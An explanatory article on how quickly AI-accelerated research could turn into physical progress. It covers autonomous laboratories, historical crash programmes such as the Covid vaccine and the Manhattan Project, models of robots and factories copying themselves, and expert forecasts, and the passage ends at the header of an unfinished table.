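In 2025 OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. To make proteins this way, biologists break open bacteria, keep the molecular machinery from inside, and add DNA and a mixture of chemicals. The machinery then makes the protein that the DNA encodes.

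Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how each round worked:

1. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of chemicals for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus some wells for comparison.
2. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, such as one that called for a chemical the laboratory did not have.
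3. Other software turned the remaining designs into instructions for robots, which filled the wells and moved the plates between instruments.
4. The plates usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours while the protein formed.
5. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein was a modified jellyfish protein that shines green, so more light meant more protein.
6. GPT-5 analysed the measurements and proposed the next mixtures.

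People chose the goal, wrote the robots' basic procedures, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, Ginkgo's staff tested the chemicals by hand and changed several of them so that the machines could dispense them more accurately.

### Six rounds in six months

GPT-5 completed six rounds in six months, designing 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in total, including those on plates outside these rounds. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, which a group at Stanford University had achieved. The best mixture also made 27% more protein per litre.

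It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the AI. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the Stanford group's paper. People had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and nobody tested these changes separately. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the paper's key ingredients before it saw the paper.

At the prices in the paper, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the Stanford one. More than four fifths of that saving came from using less DNA and bacterial extract. The standard procedure used the same amount of each in every well, so GPT-5 had little to do with choosing those amounts, although it still had to find chemicals that worked well with them. The cost per gram fell further because the yield was higher.

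The headline figure also depended on manual work. Protein production needs oxygen, which is scarcer in tiny wells, so Ginkgo's staff repeated the most promising reactions in larger tubes. In the tubes, two mixtures tied for the highest yield, at about 3 grams per litre. In the wells, one had made less than half as much protein as the other. A laboratory that relied only on the wells could easily have discarded one of its two best mixtures.

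The recipe may not work as well for other products. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the work covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee the procedures and handle chemicals.

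Most of the six months was spent on things other than designing experiments and waiting for protein to form. GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse data and propose experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Six rounds, each with an hour of design and 20 hours of protein production, would take just over five days, about 1/35 of the time the project took. To reach that speed, a lab would need enough equipment to run all of a round's plates at once, and all the chemicals ready in advance. The last three rounds took only two months, so the process was already getting faster.

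### Ten thousand chemical reactions

Making a new drug usually requires a series of chemical reactions, and chemists may abandon a promising molecule if one reaction yields too little product. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory, tried to improve one such reaction. The reaction forms a bond between carbon and nitrogen, which is found in many medicines.

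GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's own AI generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists reviewed the best and chose four to test. One proposal, which surprised the chemists, was to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds to test it, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand on a larger scale, the yield rose in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight.

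The project took three months, from the first prompt to sending the results to outside experts. Chemists chose the proposals, corrected some of the plans, prepared materials and checked the results. One chemist running three reactions every working day would have needed about 13 years to complete the project's 10,080 reactions, so by that measure the laboratory worked about 50 times as fast. But a chemist working alone would not have run that many reactions to test one additive. Many of them tested how widely the improvement applied, and a rougher answer would have taken far fewer.

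Three of the four proposals succeeded in the laboratory. That is a good rate for AI-generated ideas, but the sample is tiny and experienced chemists had picked the four from a longer list.

### Were the new materials new?

A fast laboratory can also make mistakes quickly. The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, operates with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the lab's robot arms mix ingredients, load furnaces and carry the products to an X-ray machine. Software then identifies the resulting compounds from the X-ray pattern and, if necessary, suggests another recipe.

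*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists questioned whether the software had identified the compounds correctly. An unfamiliar X-ray pattern may come from a mixture of two known crystal structures rather than a new material, according to Helix (2026), a student science magazine at Northwestern University.

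In 2024, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They believed that about two thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed.

The A-Lab team rechecked the patterns by hand and published a correction in January 2026. They confirmed 36 of the 57 target compounds and listed four others as inconclusive. The *Author correction* also explained that "novel" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science. In the title of the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues replaced "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

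Making 36 target compounds in 17 days, or about two a day, is still fast. But the dispute over what they were took more than two years to resolve. Software that misreads a result can also base its choice of the next experiment on that mistake.

The same group has since built a version of the laboratory inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, for materials that air would damage. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to search for solid materials that carry lithium ions well enough for batteries. AI agents studied earlier results, looked for patterns and anomalies, and chose new combinations of 19 metals. People still sealed the samples for the X-ray machine and helped with the electrical measurements. The team could have automated these steps, but kept some manual work because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

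The laboratory made 352 samples. Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had not improved at all, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The experiment shows that an AI can run a long search for materials, but provides little evidence that the AI got better at searching.

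### Three kinds of speed

A claim that an automated laboratory is "100 times faster" may mean that it runs more experiments per day, needs fewer experiments to get an answer, or finishes each experiment sooner. These gains have very different effects when each experiment depends on the last.

| Gain | Size so far | Effect on a series of dependent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More experiments per day | About 50 to 100 times in favourable cases | Helps only if bigger batches reduce the number of rounds |
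| Fewer experiments needed | A median of 6 times | Helps if it removes whole rounds |
| Shorter experiments | Little in these laboratories | Shortens every round |

The strongest evidence is that automated laboratories can run **more experiments per day**. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, writes that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots can work at night, and small samples let them run many tests side by side. All the reactions in the OpenAI and Ginkgo project would fill only about three litres. *The convergent laboratory* describes another team that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours, an average of one every four minutes, though each test may have lasted much longer.

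*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compare experiments chosen by an algorithm with a reference strategy, such as choosing at random. The median algorithm reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments. The advantage tended to be greater when there were more quantities to adjust, such as temperature, pressure and the amount of each ingredient. Skilled scientists usually do better than random choice, so the improvement over them is probably smaller.

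A laboratory can also run fewer experiments but need more rounds. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that grew thin films of a battery material. With only 18 experiments, the agents found that the best crystals formed between 650 and 690°C. If each experiment depended on the one before, that was 18 rounds. Molecule.one's laboratory ran 560 times as many experiments but needed only two rounds. The agents' approach saves materials, but a company in a hurry might prefer Molecule.one's.

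The main laboratory processes took about as long as they would have with people in charge. In the nitrogen-filled laboratory, heating takes 21 hours on average, compared with 37 minutes or less for each of the other automated steps. Its two furnaces hold up to six samples each, so they can process about 14 samples a day. More furnaces could raise that to nearly 40 a day before grinding became the bottleneck, assuming the grinder handles one sample at a time, but each sample would still need an average of 21 hours of heating.

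More equipment could shorten some rounds of experiments even if the underlying biology did not change. Ginkgo usually left its plates for 20 hours, but some went into a different machine that shook them and stayed for only six. At busy times, other plates had to wait up to 30 hours. Predicting a result early has saved more time, as in the battery study by Attia and colleagues.

If experiments do not depend on one another, a laboratory that runs 50 times as many tests per day and needs a sixth as many could finish a large search 300 times as fast, because the two gains multiply. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten experiments that take 21 hours each will still take almost nine days.

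### How quickly could such laboratories multiply?

Scientists can already rent time in some automated laboratories. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that lets researchers submit experiments remotely for as little as $39 per run. Carnegie Mellon University's shared laboratory has 60,000 square feet of space and over 80 major instruments. The AI company Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

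Building a large new laboratory takes much longer than renting time in an existing one. The 97-robot laboratory that Ginkgo is due to build for the US Department of Energy is not scheduled to open until 2030. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

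Part of the delay comes from connecting instruments. Most cannot communicate with one another, so specialists have to write custom software to link them. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says this usually takes weeks or months, but that the company's new standard for connecting AI agents to equipment reduces it to hours or minutes. The standard works only with devices that software can already control. A laboratory full of older equipment would need new instruments or robots to press the buttons. The A-Lab's researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that their robots could start it.

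AI is also beginning to do some of this set-up work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory and information about its equipment. The agents built a simulation of the room, practised moving a robot arm in it, and then used cameras and force sensors to correct the real arm's movements. In one test, the system prepared 96 samples to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling machine, then moved the plate of samples between instruments in 19 robotic stages. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

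The name "self-building" is a little misleading, because people had already supplied the robot and instruments for the physical experiment. The AI wrote the software and taught the robot what to do. Automating that work could save weeks of engineering each time scientists want to run a new kind of test, but it would not speed up the delivery of equipment such as furnaces and microscopes.

Reliability will affect how many people a larger network of laboratories needs. If each of the 19 robotic stages failed 1% of the time, about one run in six would stop before the end. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample can halt the night's work until a graduate student, alerted at home, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. One student couldn't do that for a thousand laboratories. Bai and colleagues' system saves successful movements as ordinary programs, which can repeat a task without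 waiting for the AI to reason about each step. The AI takes over again when something unexpected happens.

Running costs would also grow with the number of experiments. Smith and colleagues report that materials, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of automated experiments. Copying an AI researcher requires only more computing power, but doubling the number of experiments would roughly double spending on plates and chemicals unless each test became smaller or cheaper.

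Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast automated laboratory capacity could grow. If it doubled every year while research effort grew fivefold, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection, then after three years laboratory capacity would be eight times as large and research effort 125 times as large. That would be almost 16 times as much research effort for each unit of laboratory capacity. For laboratories to keep up, manufacturers would have to increase the supply of robots, instruments and materials fivefold every year too.

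## How long it takes to get from a working prototype to wide use

To keep up with AI research, manufacturers would have to make many things much faster, not only laboratory equipment. Once researchers have a working prototype, somebody still has to test it, produce it in quantity and deliver it. The shortest times on record come from programmes in which governments cared more about speed than cost.

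### Three programmes that put speed first

| Programme | Phase | Dates | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's Covid vaccine | Choosing the design | 11–13 January 2020 (2 days) | Thinking |
| | Making the first doses and preparing a trial | To 16 March 2020 (9 weeks) | Manufacturing and safety checks |
| | Small trials of safety and dose | To 27 July 2020 (19 weeks) | Volunteers' immune responses |
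| | Large trial, up to the first results | To 16 November 2020 (16 weeks) | Recruitment and infections |
| | Final analysis and US authorisation | To 18 December 2020 (about 5 weeks) | More data, then official review |
| | Vaccinating half the world, with any Covid vaccine | To early 2022 (over a year) | Production and delivery |
| Manhattan Project | From the discovery of fission to a chain reaction | December 1938–December 1942 (4 years) | Research, with little money at first |
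| | Building plants and making uranium and plutonium | February 1943–July 1945 (29 months) | Construction and production |
| | Designing the bombs | April 1943–July 1945 (27 months) | Research and experiments |
| Human Genome Project | Mapping, and improving the methods | October 1990–March 1999 (8½ years) | Slow, expensive sequencing |
| | Reading most of the draft | March 1999–June 2000 (15 months) | Number of machines |
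| | Filling gaps and correcting errors | To April 2003 (almost 3 years) | Laboratory work |

Moderna took 49 weeks to get its Covid-19 vaccine from the start of design to US authorisation, and the design took only two days. Abundant AI reasoning could have shortened some of the other phases, for example by predicting the right dose or planning the factories better. It could have done little to speed up the large trial, whose first results came after 95 of about 30,000 volunteers had caught the disease. A bigger trial would have reached that number sooner. Deliberately infecting volunteers, as some scientists proposed, would also have been faster, but that required people's consent rather than more reasoning.

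The US government saved a lot of time by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether Moderna's vaccine worked, so production could overlap with the trials. Even so, the 807 million doses that Moderna shipped in 2021 were enough for only about 5% of the world's population to get two each.

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, production mattered even more. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of the cost, and the sites that made the uranium and plutonium for over 80%. The uranium bomb was ready by early May 1945 except for its uranium, which workers did not finish until 24 July, so faster design work would not have made the bomb ready sooner.

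Better ideas about production might have sped up the Manhattan Project. It built plants for three different ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best. It dropped a fourth, the gas centrifuge, which a small team in the Soviet Union made practical in the 1950s. Centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity that the main wartime method used. If an AI had worked out the centrifuge in 1942, the project could have used much smaller factories, although it would still have had to build and test the machines.

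The Human Genome Project is the clearest example of how better methods can shorten the work. By June 2000 its laboratories could produce, in under six weeks, enough raw data to cover the whole genome. A rival company, Celera, skipped much of the mapping by breaking the genome into random pieces and using computers to work out how they overlapped. Two scientists had proposed this method in 1997, and critics had doubted it would work. AI might have produced the idea sooner, but the method was practical only with the new sequencing machines. The last 8% of the genome was not finished until 2022, after other machines made it possible to read much longer stretches of DNA.

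Developing a vaccine often takes about ten years, so the Covid programme was roughly ten times as fast, without AGI. But it had a head start from earlier research on related coronaviruses, which had shown how to stabilise the protein the vaccine contains. These three programmes are also famous because they succeeded. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but none has been approved yet. The United States also spent 15 years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. In both cases, researchers got stuck on problems that money and urgency did not solve.

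### From human workers to self-copying machines

All three programmes depended on a limited supply of skilled workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI first directed such workers and then replaced them.

| Stage | Estimated growth | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | About 10 times today's output within a few years | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
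| Robots build robots and factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Output of today's factories, and the cost of a robot |
| Very small machines copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast small animals multiply |

A tenfold rise over three years would mean doubling about every 11 months. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the tenfold rise by multiplying three rough guesses: that workers become twice as productive when AI coaches them through cameras and microphones, that firms become three times as productive under better management, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

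The guess about management looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3: Going Faster*, Binder cites US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. Management, research, computing and education together explain about a third of the differences between factories. On those figures, AI management would raise output by about 12%, and the total gain would be around 4.5-fold. Twice as many workers would also produce less than twice as much unless they had more machines.

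For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar note that US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. They calculate that manufacturers could double those buildings and equipment in about two years if they made nothing else, and that AI management could reduce the time to a year or less.

The other calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked day and night at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the office work cheaply.

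Both calculations assume that the robots' entire output goes into expansion. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and if that continued, each doubling would take about five times as long.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. They estimate that the time it takes the number of robots to double would halve after every one to five doublings. If it started at a year and halved after every three doublings, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, and the next doubling would take six or seven weeks. The doubling time would stop falling once it reached a minimum construction time, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers.

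The third stage has the weakest support. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But flies find their food ready-made and cannot produce industrial materials such as steel. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own, because the answer depends heavily on which animal is chosen.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

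Binder examines the second stage in more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of four posts. He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He replaces all the workers with robots and AI, keeps the technology of 2017, and calculates how fast the industries could grow if they mostly supplied one another. With factories running day and night, the doubling time rises as he adds more realistic assumptions:

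| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 10 months |
| Somebody has to make the robots and computers | 10½ months |
| Mining becomes harder and cleaner energy replaces fossil fuels | 12 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | About 2.2 years |

These rates apply to an economy already organised for growth, which no existing economy is. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would have to rise to about 17%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2: Transition Dynamics*, Binder finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, and that the first doubling would probably take about four years. The second would take about two more. The first decade would therefore contain perhaps five doublings instead of ten, which is still a 32-fold increase.

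With cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, no offices, and some older production methods that used more workers and fewer machines, Binder estimates that the economy could eventually double every four to eight months. At that speed, delays become very important. In a simple version of his model:

growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × L)

Here r is the growth rate if new factories could start work immediately, and L is the delay before they do. If L is six months and r is 2 a year, output doubles about every seven months. If factories become ten times as productive, raising r to 20, output still takes about 2.4 months to double, which is only three times as fast. Some of the delay is hard to remove. Binder allows about 90 days for processing advanced chips at today's speed and two weeks for precast concrete to harden.

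Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would greatly increase growth, even without automated research. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables show what fully automated factories could do, not whether anyone will be able to automate them.

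### A power supply that doubles in weeks

In an economy that runs on solar power, the energy supply is the slowest part to reproduce. A typical silicon panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, and a solar economy can't grow faster than its panels replace that energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder designs a system that is much quicker to reproduce.

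Today's solar panels last about 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, nearly all of that lifetime comes too late to matter. Binder therefore gives up durability by using a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that lasts one year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down, as farmers do with plastic sheeting. The film would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day. Adding cables, voltage converters and batteries made largely from iron ore raises that to about ten days for a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres. With the factories and the time needed to build them included, Binder calculates that the system would double in about 16 days. The doubling times of his other designs, with allowances for slower transport, range from about ten days to a month.

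The estimate depends on abundant robot labour and on solar cells made from two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well. Nobody yet makes these cells on a large scale, and they would have to survive a year outdoors under a thin film. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model to estimate how light each factory could be. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips might not, because they need longer supply chains.

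Even if everything worked, growth this fast could not last long. By Binder's figures, supplying the world's present 18 terawatts would take about 450,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Growing from 18 terawatts to that level would take between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short much earlier, at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

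Epoch AI knows of no other public estimate of how quickly AI workers could build one specific futuristic technology. The design is good evidence that no law of physics limits energy production to doubling once a year. It is much weaker evidence about how soon anyone could build the first such system, since its parts have never worked together.

### What robots could do in late 2026

All of these estimates depend on robots that can do almost any physical job. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model can control robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids.

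In the best-known result, a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the test lasted or how fast the robot worked. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot placing ten would make at least one mistake about a third of the time.

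Other tasks show both how fast robots are improving and how unreliable they still are. The technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), lists success rates for the new model and its predecessor:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

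Forecasters have underestimated robots before. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published household challenges for humanoids. Robots beat them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

General-purpose language models are already good at programming robots. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.7 model completed programming tasks with a robot dog at least ten times as fast as human teams. The models are much worse at moving robots directly. In other Anthropic tests, they mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but did better when they supervised software trained to control the robot.

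Robots have so far brought useful but modest gains on building sites. At a solar farm in California, human crews working alongside four panel-placing robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, according to Future Timeline (2026). Binder's solar estimate requires robots to do the whole job, including making the panels and the machines that make them.

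The number of robots is a separate problem. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. If the number started at 100,000 and doubled every year, it would reach about 100 million after ten years. Car factories could speed up production in the early years by switching to robots. Binder's model projects tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation.

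### Permits, land, suppliers and consent

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production.

Permits and grid connections can delay new factories and power plants. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Its factory near Berlin received final approval and delivered its first cars in the same month, 28 months after the company announced the project. In the United States, power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier. Binder's fastest estimates assume that such delays disappear.

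A determined government could remove most of the regulatory barriers, and a company could move to a country with fewer rules. Binder argues that competition would make a lasting ban very difficult, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer than its neighbours. He considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a two-year delay is enough to prevent a decade of new technology from reaching people within months.

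Haste can also be dangerous. In April 1955 US officials licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it had worked in a trial. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. A faster review is safe only if something else catches such mistakes, and AI might be able to do that by checking every batch.

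Governments can also take land. The US Army acquired about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the Manhattan Project, and some families had only a few weeks to leave. At Hanford in Washington State, where the project made plutonium, underground tanks still hold radioactive waste from decades of production. An economy that doubled every few months could do far more damage before anyone had measured it.

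**Suppliers.** A government cannot obtain a part by ordering it if nobody has the equipment to make it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. A country without access to these machines would have to reproduce much of this supply network. New mines often need more than ten years of exploration and studies, then two or three years of construction. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth. This addresses the cost of mining better than the delay, although companies can usually expand existing mines faster than they can open new ones.

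Some long waits are mostly time spent in a queue. Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to build, but customers may wait years for one. A rich buyer can pay to go first, but that speeds up one project by delaying another. Speeding up every project would require more transformer factories.

People also have to agree to take part in trials, live near new factories and use their products. A government could force them, but it would risk injuring people and losing their trust, and they might then refuse the next technology even if it was safe. Binder warns that automation could weaken the public's power to refuse. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and rulers who could get money and military strength from machines would have less reason to listen to citizens.

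### Technologies that need almost no production

Software avoids most of these delays because copying it takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a company with a powerful new AI model can run millions of copies straight away, whereas building millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years. The new model still needs chips, but it can use the ones that ran the old model.

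New software can also improve machines that people already own. In May 2018 the magazine *Consumer Reports* criticised Tesla's Model 3 for taking 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Within days Tesla sent out a software update over the internet, and the magazine's test car stopped in 133 feet. If robots became common, a better AI model could improve millions of them overnight. The update could not give them stronger motors, and a hospital or airline would want to test it first.

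A physical product can also skip this stage if there is already plenty of it. In March 2020 British researchers began testing existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals already stocked it, and doctors in Britain's health service could start prescribing it for Covid that day.

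## What forecasters expect and which measurements would separate the views

Most survey questions are about technology as a whole, even though some technologies spread much faster than others. A new use for a drug that hospitals already stock can spread in a day, while a new power station can wait years for a grid connection. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has come closest to asking for a speed-up factor.

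### A tenfold speed-up within two years

In October 2023, for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely the rate of global technological improvement was to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median estimate was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years.

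AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those the emails reached. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 298 answered this one. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median for thirty years was also 80%.

These answers are three years old, and they don't show which view the researchers held. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives a roughly tenfold pace after two years, but that is far too slow for a decade of progress in a month. Someone who expects long delays could also answer 80% for thirty years. Both periods also start only once machines can do every task, including the physical work that Jones expects to hold research back.

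### Fast research, slow growth

Newer surveys cover what would happen if AI became very good at research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the public, and "superforecasters" (people with exceptionally accurate prediction records). In its "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI can shrink years of research into months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, the economists expected the US economy to be growing by only about 3.5% a year in 2050.

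Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement was more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would exist. If so, better evidence about AI's abilities would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Forecasts of US life expectancy, now 79, also imply only a modest speedup. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a summer 2026 survey of its panel of AI experts. The median expert expected life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The rapid forecast is a gain of 16 years over 77 years, about 1.2 times the 13 years gained over the previous 77. By contrast, Amodei suggested that lifespans might double within a decade. Some of the gap may arise because life expectancy is harder to raise once few people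 die young.

In a small pilot study, METR (2025) and the same institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the groups were told to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, respectively. The groups disagreed more about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians for these were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and the gap did not close even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI.

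Expectations also seem to vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The staff see unreleased models, which may explain the difference, but people who expect an explosion may also be more likely to take those jobs.

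Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These misses are a reason to distrust slow forecasts for AI and mathematics, but they are little evidence about forecasts for drugs or factories.

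### Why argument has not closed the gap

In an October 2025 interview with Cotra for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin put the lowest serious estimates of AI's effect at an extra 0.3 percentage points of economic growth a year, and the highest at growth of 1,000% a year or more. People at both ends have heard each other's reasons and still disagree.

Cotra thinks each side relies on a different stretch of history. Sceptics of fast progress look at the past 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies kept growing by about 2% a year as electricity, television, computers and the internet arrived. Believers look at the past 10,000 years. Growth may have been about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so 2% is already a large acceleration, and they see no reason why growth shouldn't accelerate again.

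Each side can also explain away the other's arguments. Sceptics say people have always expected the next invention to speed everything up. They can find a story about robots building robots plausible and still assume it leaves out some delay. Their opponents say sceptics always assume there will be bottlenecks, and that the specific bottlenecks sceptics name might bring growth down from 1,000%, but not as low as 10%, let alone 2%.

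Neither historical period settles the question. Earlier inventions could not do research by themselves, so they are an imperfect guide to one that can. Estimates of ancient growth are very rough, and they come from a time when more food supported more people, who produced more ideas. AI would have to complete a similar feedback loop, including the physical work, for the comparison with ancient growth to hold.

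Forecasts are hard to interpret partly because people use terms like AGI loosely. Cotra recalls a panel of ten people where seven or eight expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Eight then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI. Economic growth is also an unreliable measure. A reader of Wiblin's summary of the interview pointed out that AI has made a vast amount of video and art, but so cheaply that it adds almost nothing to measured output.

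Opinions change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Cotra wants people to make near-term predictions, explain how these follow from their wider views, and then check who was right.

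### Predictions that differ

The table gives rough predictions for six things researchers could measure. These predictions follow from the models and arguments on each side, but few of the people involved have committed to the numbers.

| Measurement | Days to months | A few years | Many years |
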